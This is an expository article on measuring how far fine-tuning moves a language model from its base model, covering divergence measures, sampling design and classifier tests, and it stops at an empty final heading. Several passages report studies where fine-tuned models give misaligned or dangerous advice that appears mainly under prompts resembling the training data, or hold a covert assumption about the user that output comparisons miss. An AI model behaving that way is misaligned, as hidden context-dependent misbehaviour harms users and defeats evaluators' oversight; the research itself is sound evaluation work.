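# Measuring How Much Fine-Tuning Changed a Language Model by Comparing It with Its Base Model

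## Base models, tuned models and ways to say how far apart they are

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant. A model that has been through one or more stages of post-training is a tuned model. People who build, study or audit these systems often want to know how much post-training changed the model. One way to find out is to compare what the base and tuned models write.

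The difference between a base model and a tuned model is sometimes obvious from their output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one of each continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes about the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models name the correct president, so how far apart they are depends on what one measures.

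The boundary between the phases is also less clear than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose base models first train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in that second batch. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and comparing a tuned model with it doesn't measure the effect of that earlier training.

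### A model as a probability distribution

For any prompt x, a language model gives a probability to every possible response y. It builds that probability token by token, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, set out:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it, and the last is the probability of stopping there. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer and computed the exact probability of each answer. Without the stopping factor, the probability of "1" would also count answers such as "17" that begin with a 1.

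A real prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, but a toy example with only three, A, B and C, is enough to show how the measures work.

| Response | Base | Tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Log of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.470 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.386 |

### What each kind of post-training does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as minimising the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples, where x is the prompt and y is the response. This makes the example responses as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, pretraining uses the same loss function. In practice, SFT makes some changes. The loss is computed only on the response, so the model learns to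 write replies and not users' questions, and the text is formatted with a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark user and assistant turns. If the example writers had answered A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, perfect imitation would produce exactly the tuned model in the table. The model also learns any habits of length or layout in the examples.

Preference tuning trains on judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people prefer. They then train the language model on its own responses to increase the score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the model's KL divergence (defined below) from the model that this stage started with. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal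 solution, which is the starting model's probability for each response multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, rewards of 1.86, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C multiply the base probabilities by 6.4, 2 and 1, and rescaling gives the tuned column exactly. Halving β with the same rewards gives roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula to use the log ratio of tuned to starting probability in place of the reward, and fits that to the preference pairs directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports performance similar to or better than that of existing RLHF algorithms without any reinforcement learning. The starting model is usually the product of SFT, so the penalty ties the tuned model to the SFT model and only indirectly to the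 base.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's learned reward model with a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026). The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Two solutions that reach the right answer earn the same reward, however differently they are written. Developers may also leave out the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers did this for its reasoning version, so no explicit term in the objective kept that model near its starting point.

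Developers usually apply these stages in sequence. The Olmo 3 reasoning model went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts, while another version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR. Newer recipes have more branches. Lambert describes several 2026 models whose makers trained separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning, then trained a single final model to match all of them. Because one base model can have several tuned descendants, a distance from base to tuned always applies to a particular pair of models.

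### Entropy, total variation, KL and JS divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a single model's answers are. It is the average of −log p(y) over the model's own responses, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The base model in the example has an entropy of 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers, and the tuned model has 0.61. Raising e to those powers gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which is 2.8 for the base model and 1.8 for the tuned model. A large enough fall in entropy is called mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few typical answers. But entropy doesn't show which answers gained probability. A tuned model that gave A 0.05, B 0.15 and C 0.80 would also have an entropy of 0.61 nats but would behave very differently from the one in the example.

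Total variation compares two models directly. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define it as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and show that for a countable set of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. Here that is (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30. In words, 30% of the probability has moved from some answers to others. The event with the largest gap is simply "the response is A", at 0.80 against 0.50. Total variation also fixes distinguishability: the best possible judge, shown one response from a model picked by coin toss, would name the right model 65% of the time, which is one half plus half of 0.30. For the rearranged model with 0.80 on C, total variation from the base is 0.60, so it catches the difference that entropy misses. (Some authors leave out the factor of a half, which doubles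 every value.)

KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler, averages the log ratio in the table's last column. The average needs a source of responses, and there are two candidates. Reverse KL, KL(tuned ‖ base), draws them from the tuned model:

0.80 × 0.470 − 0.15 × 0.693 − 0.05 × 1.386 ≈ 0.203 nats

A response from the tuned model is thus typically (by geometric mean) about 1.22 times as probable under the tuned model as under the base. Forward KL, KL(base ‖ tuned), uses responses from the base model and divides the base model's probability by the tuned model's, so it mostly reflects what the tuned model has stopped doing, whereas reverse KL mostly reflects what it now does. Forward KL is about 0.250 nats, which means a response from the base model is typically about 1.28 times as probable under the base as under the tuned model. It is larger than reverse KL here because half of the base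 model's answers are B or C, which the tuned model gives two and four times less often, respectively.

The gap between forward and reverse KL can be infinite. Suppose the tuned model gave A 0.80, B 0.20 and C nothing. Total variation would still be 0.30 and reverse KL would rise only to about 0.295, but forward KL would be infinite because the base model sometimes answers C and the tuned model never does. Gibbs and Su also note that KL is not a true metric, since it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. KL is useful because it adds up over independent parts. Ten unrelated questions, each with the probabilities in the table, have a joint reverse KL of 2.03 nats. Total variation instead approaches its maximum of 1 as questions are added or responses get longer, so it soon has little room to register further change.

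Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the average of the two models' KL divergences from their equal mixture, which here has probabilities 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125. The result is about 0.054 nats. JS divergence is the same in both directions and always finite. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, only when the models have no response in common. If a fair coin toss picks the model, JS divergence is the average information that one response gives about which model was picked. The example is at about 8% of the maximum, which looks much smaller than a total variation of 0.30, although both numbers describe the same pair of models.

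### Four questions inside "how much did it change?"

The phrase "how much fine-tuning changed a model" combines four questions: whether anything changed, how much the output changed, what changed, and what the change means for the model's behaviour. A measure that is useful for one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

A test of whether a model has changed gives a yes-or-no answer, and a very small change is enough for a yes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. They then checked whether the averages for two versions differed by more than they would if the records were randomly reshuffled between the versions. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning even though the prompt was unrelated to the training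 data, probably because fine-tuning slightly changes almost all of a model's weights at once. A positive result does not show whether users would notice the change.

Total variation and the divergences measure the size of a change. Ansari's random-number experiment is a real example to set beside the toy one. When asked for an integer from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B spread its answers almost evenly, with a probability of about 0.03 on the number 17. The tuned version put 0.9996 on 17. Those figures imply a total variation of about 0.97 and a reverse KL of about 3.5 nats, which is close to as far apart as two models can get on this prompt. The base model saw two worked examples, while the tuned model saw a chat template with the start of the answer already filled in, so some of the distance may come from the format, though hardly most of it. In all 15 pairs of models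 compared, the answers became less uniform after tuning, though in some pairs only modestly.

A distance doesn't show what changed, because it has no direction. The smaller Gemma 3 1B ended up almost as far from an even spread as the larger model (0.964 against 0.966 in total variation), but it favoured a different answer, 15. Finding out what a model now favours requires looking at its responses, or at the probabilities of particular ones.

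The distance between two models limits how much their behaviour can differ. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, proves that the change in a model's average score on a task, with scores between 0 and 1, cannot exceed the average of √(2 × reverse KL) over the task's prompts. For the toy example, that limit is 0.64. A tighter limit is 0.32, because such a score can never change by more than the total variation, which is at most √(KL/2). If A is the correct answer and the others are wrong, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, a change equal to the full total variation of 0.30. If A, B and C are three wordings of the same correct answer, accuracy does not change. A small divergence can therefore rule out a large change in the average score on those prompts, but a large divergence does not show whether behaviour changed.

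*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, already a tuned model, with a copy trained further on risky financial advice. Average response length fell from 495.8 tokens to 68.1 after the further training. The change that matters most for safety, a tendency to give unethical or dangerous advice, appeared on just 3.4% of the test prompts, and in every one of those cases it was the retrained model that showed it. Most measures of output distance would react strongly to the drop in length, so a single distance would mostly have reflected the shorter responses.

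### Why every output measure depends on the prompts

Each quantity above is defined for a single prompt. To get one number for a pair of models, researchers average over a collection of prompts, as Amini and colleagues note for KL divergence. The result depends on which prompts the researchers choose. For example, the toy prompt has a reverse KL of 0.203 nats, but averaging it with 99 prompts on which the two models agree perfectly gives 0.002 nats for the same two models.

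The choice of prompts matters more when the change depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless chat. Earlier work had found that training on the insecure code alone makes a model misbehave on a wide range of unrelated questions. With the mixtures, even one that was 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate for the 90% mixture was 25.0%. Anyone who sampled only the plain questions would have concluded that training had barely changed the model's behavior.

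Using more prompts of the same kind does not necessarily help reveal a difference. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, but neither of their two methods found the assumption, because few of the prompts could bring it out and even those rarely did. Chauvin and colleagues adopt a definition under which two models are equivalent only if their responses have the same distribution for every prompt. Comparing outputs on a finite set of prompts therefore cannot show that two models are equivalent, though a difference on one prompt is enough to show that they are not.

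## Collecting text from both models under equal conditions

To compare text from the two models, a researcher chooses prompts, puts them in a format both models can process, fixes the sampling settings and response length, draws several responses per prompt, and sets some prompts aside for testing. Most of these steps are straightforward, but the format is the hardest to get right because a tuned model is trained on input in a chat template and a base model may not have been.

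### Choosing the prompts

The prompts should resemble the text that the question is about. Both models need the same prompts, or a judge could tell the outputs apart by topic. Fragments of ordinary documents are a safe start, since any language model can continue them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of whether companies that sell access to a model are running the version they advertise. They tried it on sets of 25 Wikipedia fragments, each 100 characters long and in one of five languages, with as few as 10 responses per fragment on average. They repeated the experiments with ten different sets of 25, in case one set was unusually easy or hard.

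### The chat template

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran into the format problem with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The tuned version tends to answer questions such as "what fascinates you?" with talk of consciousness and meaning, and they wanted to know whether the base model does too. The base model produced gibberish when they put the questions in the chat template, so they gave it plain text with a short instruction to answer the question and kept the template for the tuned model. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's responses and 34% of the tuned model's, and "experience" appeared in 15% and 35%, respectively.

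Those figures reflect both the tuned model's different weights and the different text it was given, since any language model's output depends on the text before it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge this and suggest a cleaner version, which they did not run, in which the base model's prompt begins with a few examples of the format.

One remedy is to give both models the same plain prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict people's choices in bargaining and other games. Each prompt ended in an unfinished data record, and the study recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible decision as the next word. With every model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in about 91% of comparisons (a ratio of 9.7 to 1). That share fell to about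 83% (5.0 to 1) when both models received plain text, and to about 84% (5.3 to 1) when both received the chat template. Mismatched formats therefore accounted for only part of the base models' advantage.

The templated result also shows that some base models work better with a template than Qwen3-1.7B did, at least when they only have to supply one word. But Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed decisions, which would remove many models that couldn't handle the format. They also tried rewording the prompts as ordinary prose, but the base models then put so little probability on the allowed decisions that the comparison was unusable.

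*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a similar check on Qwen2.5 models, scored on how well they agree with a reference ordering. The tuned model agreed more than the base at every model size, with or without the template, but the template made the average margin much larger for two of the tuned models. A poor choice of format may therefore distort the measured size of a change without altering its direction. *LLM DNA* (2025), which fingerprints models from their responses to predict which ones are related, found that leaving out the template improved accuracy by 1–3%, and argues that plain text gives a fairer comparison.

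Comparing the models on plain text alone can understate the change. In post-training, the tuned model learned to behave in a certain way after a template, and some of what it learned may not appear without that cue. For example, the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code misbehaved far more when the prompt resembled their training data. It is therefore worth running the tuned model both with and without the template.

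In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) did this with eight pairs of models. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, and each model answered each one ten times. Another language model then marked which responses contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") and which claimed inner experience ("I feel").

| Response contains | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
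| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

For disclaimers, the new weights account for 24 points of the rise and the template for another 17. In the second row, the tuned weights nearly tripled claims of experience in plain text, and the template then almost eliminated them. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss this and show only a slight reduction from post-training. Maczan did not run the base models with the template, so we can't tell from these figures whether it would have affected them too.

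The effect of the chat template varies between models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to pick answers at random with stated probabilities, then measured the total variation distance between 200 picks and the target distribution. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, given three worked examples, scored 0.203, while the tuned version, given a chat template and no examples, scored 0.540. In a separate run, both versions received the same three examples and no template. They scored 0.198 and 0.459, so roughly three-quarters of the gap remained. The SFT version of OLMo-2 scored almost the same in both setups (0.321 with the template, 0.317 without).

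Templates also make the text less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with the full template and as bare text. They scored variety by how much the responses to a prompt differed in meaning or, for open-ended requests such as news stories, by how widely the topics ranged. Responses to bare text were more varied in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from one collection, its score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without. Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless ones restored only a little of the variety, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety.

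Anyone who compares a tuned model given its template with a base model given plain text will attribute this narrowing to the new weights in general, although much of it disappears when the template is removed. More variety isn't always better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general questions, Yun and colleagues found that answers had a higher win rate with the template than with plain text.

### Giving the base model example dialogues

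A base model can also imitate an assistant if its prompt contains a few dialogues to continue. Without them, base models tend to repeat the question, invent further questions or add loosely related background, according to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the question, with a description of a helpful assistant and three polished example answers. Lin and colleagues tested it on their own set of 1,000 questions, with other language models scoring the answers from 1 to 5. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's score from 2.90 to 4.33, while the tuned version scored 4.47. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version.

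Later results were less favourable to prompting. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions and a 10-point scale. The tuned model had the higher average in all nine of their pairs. The gap ranged from 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B to 2.49 for GPT-4, and URIAL did worst on the follow-up questions, which its examples do not cover.

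The base model copies the style of example dialogues, which is a drawback when measuring change. When Zhao and colleagues paired the example questions with answers to unrelated kinds of question, Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score fell from 6.95 to 3.73, below the 6.25 it got with no examples. A distance between a prompted base model and a tuned model therefore depends partly on who wrote the examples. Giving the tuned model the same examples, as Jang and colleagues did, removes most of that problem.

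### Temperature, truncation and length

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A value below 1 favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the three-answer example from the previous section, sampling the base model at a temperature of one third gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Changing the temperature alone almost reproduces the tuned model's probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so both models need to be sampled at the same temperature. Karouzos and colleagues used a single temperature for all their Olmo 3 checkpoints.

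Truncation drops unlikely tokens before sampling. The common "top-p 0.9" rule keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the toy example, this would remove C from the tuned model but leave all three answers in the base model, raising the forward KL from 0.25 nats to infinity. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids this and draws responses from the distributions that total variation and KL compare.

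The same sampling settings affect the two models differently. Zhao and colleagues found that, for Mistral-7B-v0.2, changing temperature and top-p affected the quality of the base model's answers a good deal and the tuned model's hardly at all. At a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, the base model scored 6.61 without any examples, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. At a temperature of 1, some of the distance between two models may come only from the base model sampling unlikely text. Repeating the comparison at a lower temperature shows how much this sampling affects the result.

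Responses from both models also need the same length limit, because a difference in length can dominate a comparison. The prompt alone can change length a great deal. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B averaged 87 words per answer with ordinary examples in the prompt and 200 with URIAL's examples, while the tuned version averaged 247. Gao and colleagues stopped every response at 50 tokens and padded the shorter ones. Discarding short responses removes more text from whichever model stops sooner, so it is better to cut both models' responses at the same point, keep the short ones and report the original lengths separately. If a base model finishes its answer and starts writing the user's next question, the researcher should cut the response there too and apply the same rule to both models.

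### Several responses per prompt, and separate test prompts

With only one response per prompt from each model, a difference between the two responses could come from a difference between the models or from the variation in what each model writes when given the same prompt again. Ten responses from each model give 45 pairs within each model and 100 pairs between them for every prompt, so the difference between the models can be compared with each model's own variation.

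Ten responses to one prompt give less information than one response to each of ten prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a disclaimer rate of 87.5% on 96 responses, 12 to each of eight prompts. Treating all 96 as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 79.4% to 92.7%. Resampling whole prompts instead gave a wider interval of 77.1% to 96.9%.

For the same reason, a researcher who trains a classifier to tell the models apart should split the data by prompt. If responses to "pick a number from 1 to 30" are in both the training and the test set, the classifier can learn that "17" means the tuned model and score well without learning anything that applies to other prompts.

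### Control comparisons

Two batches from the same model almost never match exactly. If a model chose evenly among five answers, two batches of 200 would typically show a total variation of about 0.08 by chance. A tuned model should therefore be compared with itself first. Gao and colleagues drew both batches from one model, computed the distance, and repeated this 1,000 times to learn how large a distance chance could produce. Shuffling the responses between the two models' batches instead takes less computation because it needs no new text, though it may miss more real differences.

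The similarity among a tuned model's repeated answers also indicates how closely a prompted base model can be expected to match it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used this reference to compare prompted base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with their tuned versions. As the prompts included more of the tuned model's responses, the base model's wording moved closer to the tuned model's, until the range of similarity between the two models overlapped substantially with the range among the tuned model's own answers. Comparing the base model's output with and without the prompts also shows how much it can change while the weights stay the same.

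The difference between base model samples at two temperatures is another reference for judging how much fine-tuning changed the model. Changing the temperature doesn't change how a model ranks possible next tokens, so it can't reproduce some changes. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve starting models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and compared them with fine-tuned versions at a temperature of 1. Even choosing the best temperature for each prompt after the fact did not match fine-tuning, and at a temperature of 3 no model gave valid answers more than 30% of the time.

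Testing a different fine-tune of the same base model shows whether a change comes from training it as an assistant or from further training of any kind. Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on trillions more tokens without instructions. On their random-choice task, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned model, so extra training alone does not explain the tuned model's failure.

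### A sampling plan

To compare a 7-billion-parameter base model with its tuned version, for example, a reasonable plan is to use 400 prompts, half of them document openings and half questions in the format "Question: … Answer:". Each prompt gets 10 responses of at most 200 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncating the sampling distribution, unless the table gives another setting.

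| Batch of 4,000 responses | Compare with | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain | Tuned, plain | New weights, same format |
| Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | The template |
| Tuned, template | Base, plain | Everything a user would notice |
| Tuned, plain, second batch | Tuned, plain | Chance |
| Base, plain, temperature 0.7 | Base, plain | Sampling settings |
| Base, three example dialogues | Base, plain | Prompting |
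| Tuned, same three dialogues | Base, three example dialogues | New weights, chat-like format |
| Another fine-tune of the base, plain | Base, plain | A different kind of further training |

That comes to 32,000 responses and at most 6.4 million tokens. Before generating all of them, the researcher should read about 50 from each batch, because automatic checks can miss bad text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors for repeated words did not flag text that mostly recycled the same phrases.

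Of the 400 prompts, 300 are for training any classifier and 100 are for testing it, so a test of two batches has 2,000 responses. The standard error on an accuracy near 50% would be about 1.1 percentage points if all the responses were independent, and 5 points if the classifier always got the responses to a given prompt either all right or all wrong. The actual standard error will be somewhere between these, so a researcher who can't run the full plan should reduce the number of responses per prompt before the number of prompts.

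## Testing whether a classifier can tell the two models' text apart

A classifier two-sample test checks whether post-training changed a model's output. A classifier is trained to tell the model's responses from the base model's, then scored on responses it has not seen. If the output were unchanged, the classifier would do no better than chance. The test needs only text, so it also works on models that a company offers online without releasing the weights.

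### The test step by step

The procedure that Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* has five steps. Applied to a base and a tuned model, they are:

1. Label each base model response 0 and each tuned model response 1, with equal numbers of both.
2. Shuffle the responses and split them, by prompt, into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that a response came from the tuned model.
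4. Apply it to the test set, counting any probability above one half as a guess of "tuned", and compute the share of correct guesses.
5. Compare that accuracy with the accuracies that chance would produce if the models were identical.

If the two models are identical, each guess has a 1/2 chance of being correct. The number of correct guesses then follows a binomial distribution, and for large n the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test responses, excluding those used to train the classifier.

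Suppose the classifier gets 530 of 1,000 test responses right. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(1/4,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so 53% is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Guessing would produce an accuracy at least that high about 3% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, an accuracy above 52.6% counts as evidence that the models differ.

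A test of this size would still miss many real differences of the same magnitude. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. If the classifier's true accuracy is 53%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a power of only about 60% with 1,000 test responses. Raising the power to 80% would take about 1,700 responses, or about 15,500 if the true accuracy were 51%. Using more responses for testing leaves fewer for training, and the flexible classifiers that pick up subtle patterns need the most training data.

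The chance distribution still holds with ten responses per prompt, provided that both models supply ten. For example, if the models are identical, a classifier that labels every response about volcanoes "tuned" gets all ten tuned responses to a volcano prompt right and all ten base responses wrong, so its accuracy on that prompt is exactly 50%. The sampling plan in the previous section has 2,000 test responses, so its threshold is 51.8%. The larger standard errors given there apply instead to estimates of the classifier's accuracy on new prompts.

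### What accuracy and log loss reveal about distance

Accuracy also gives a minimum for the size of the difference, since no classifier can beat the best possible judge in the long run. Rearranging that judge's accuracy, one half plus half the total variation, gives:

total variation ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 53% therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.06, ignoring sampling error. The one-sided 95% lower limit on that accuracy is 50.4%, so the data in the example only show that the total variation is at least about 0.008.

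*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) shows that the best judge needs only the probability that each source gives to the response, and picks the source with the higher probability. Anyone with the weights of both models can compute these two probabilities without training a classifier. A classifier that sees only text has to approximate the comparison, and may do so badly. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the models are identical or that the classifier is weak, so low accuracy never shows that two models are close.

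Human readers can't see from a single text that a model's output lacks variety. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each headline was in a mix of headlines written by people and by a summarisation model. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, a simple classifier using only these ratings identified the source correctly 71% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7 the headlines read better, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 54%. Adding the model's own probability for each headline raised that to 87%, because the lower temperature had made the headlines much less varied. Post-training often narrows a model's output too, so readers who can't tell the tuned text from the base text may be missing a large change.

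The classifier's probabilities contain more information than its guesses. Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. By Bayes' rule, the best judge gives a response y this probability of being from the tuned model:

p(tuned | y) = p_tuned(y) / (p_tuned(y) + p_base(y))

JS divergence averages the log of almost the same ratio. The only difference is that its denominator is the mean of the two probabilities instead of their sum, and that factor of a half adds ln 2 to every term. This gives:

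JS divergence = ln 2 − log loss of the best judge

Any other classifier has a higher expected log loss than the best judge, so:

JS divergence ≥ ln 2 − held-out log loss

In the three-answer example, the best possible classifier gives the tuned model a probability of 0.615 after an A, 0.333 after a B and 0.2 after a C. Its log loss is 0.639, and subtracting that from 0.693 gives the JS divergence of 0.054. A cruder classifier that makes the same guesses but always reports 65% confidence has a log loss of 0.647, which shows only that the divergence is at least 0.046. One that always reports 99% confidence is still 65% accurate, but its log loss is 1.62, so its lower bound is negative and therefore useless. Adjusting the classifier's confidence on held-back training data before computing the log loss is therefore worthwhile.

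Another option is to test the classifier's probabilities directly. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) average the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), over the responses from one source and compare the result with the averages they get after shuffling the labels. In their experiments, this test was more powerful than one based on accuracy, which gives a guess made with 51% confidence the same weight as one made with 99%. If the classifier's probabilities were perfect, the log odds would equal the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and their average over tuned responses would be the reverse KL. With an imperfect classifier, the average can be too high or too low, so it estimates the KL but is not a lower bound on it.

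### How well classifiers do in practice

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, the most detailed study of this kind, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 texts from each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They fine-tuned LLM2vec, a language model adapted to represent whole texts, to identify which model wrote a text from its first 512 tokens. The classifier was 97.1% accurate on five commercial chatbots, where guessing would give 20%. It was 96.3% accurate on four tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and 87.3% accurate on the four corresponding base models.

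The classifier also distinguished text from the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8% accuracy. Taken at face value, that implies a total variation of at least 0.94. Its accuracy was only 77.0% when distinguishing the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from the tuned 14-billion-parameter one.

However, the 96.8% figure may not fairly measure the effect of post-training. Sun and colleagues report it in a single sentence and do not state which prompts each version received. In their main experiments, the tuned models answered questions from UltraChat, a set of chat dialogues, and always took the most likely next token. The base models continued fragments of web pages at a temperature of 0.6, with a repetition penalty. If the Qwen comparison reused those texts, the classifier could have succeeded by distinguishing answers to questions from continuations of web pages. This would be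 a more extreme version of the chat-template problem, because the prompts would differ in content as well as format.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues is better evidence that fine-tuning alone can make models easy to tell apart. They fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, one on responses from Llama and one on responses from Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. In the opposite experiment, they fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Gemma families on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. These models were recognisable mostly because of the text they had learned to imitate.

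Decoding settings had much less effect. When the classifier had to identify which of two sampling methods the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had used, accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%. When it had to pick among five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. A base model may be more sensitive to these settings, as Zhao and colleagues found for answer quality.

The 59.6% accuracy also shows how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible judge. The classifier was comparing ordinary sampling with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), which gives one fixed response to each prompt. A judge with access to the model could regenerate that response, and a long sampled response would almost never match it exactly, so the best possible accuracy must be close to 100%.

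Sun and colleagues altered the texts and retrained the classifier to find out what its accuracy depended on. The table gives its accuracy at identifying which of four model families produced a text, where guessing would give 25%.

| Text given to the classifier | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Prompt asks for one paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% | – |
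| Prompt asks for plain text without formatting | 91.4% | – |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Only the markdown formatting kept | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 57.5% | 44.7% |

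Word choice was enough for the classifier to reach 88.9% accuracy on the tuned models, so it didn't need length, formatting or word order. It could also use other clues, since it did about as well after another model had reworded all the text. The model families apparently differ in content as well as phrasing.

These controls compare families with each other, so the results may not carry over to a base model and its own tuned version. In the markdown row, headings, bold text and lists identify tuned models fairly well but base models hardly at all, probably because base models mostly write plain text. A classifier comparing a base model with its tuned version could therefore get much of its accuracy from formatting alone. Running the test with and without the markdown would show how much of the accuracy depends on it.

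Accuracy also depends on the type of classifier. With BERT, an older and smaller network, it fell from 87.3% to 66.0% on the four base models. It was still 91.5% on the tuned models, whose differences are evidently easier to find. Accuracies from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same classifier and similar amounts of training data.

### Why accuracy saturates

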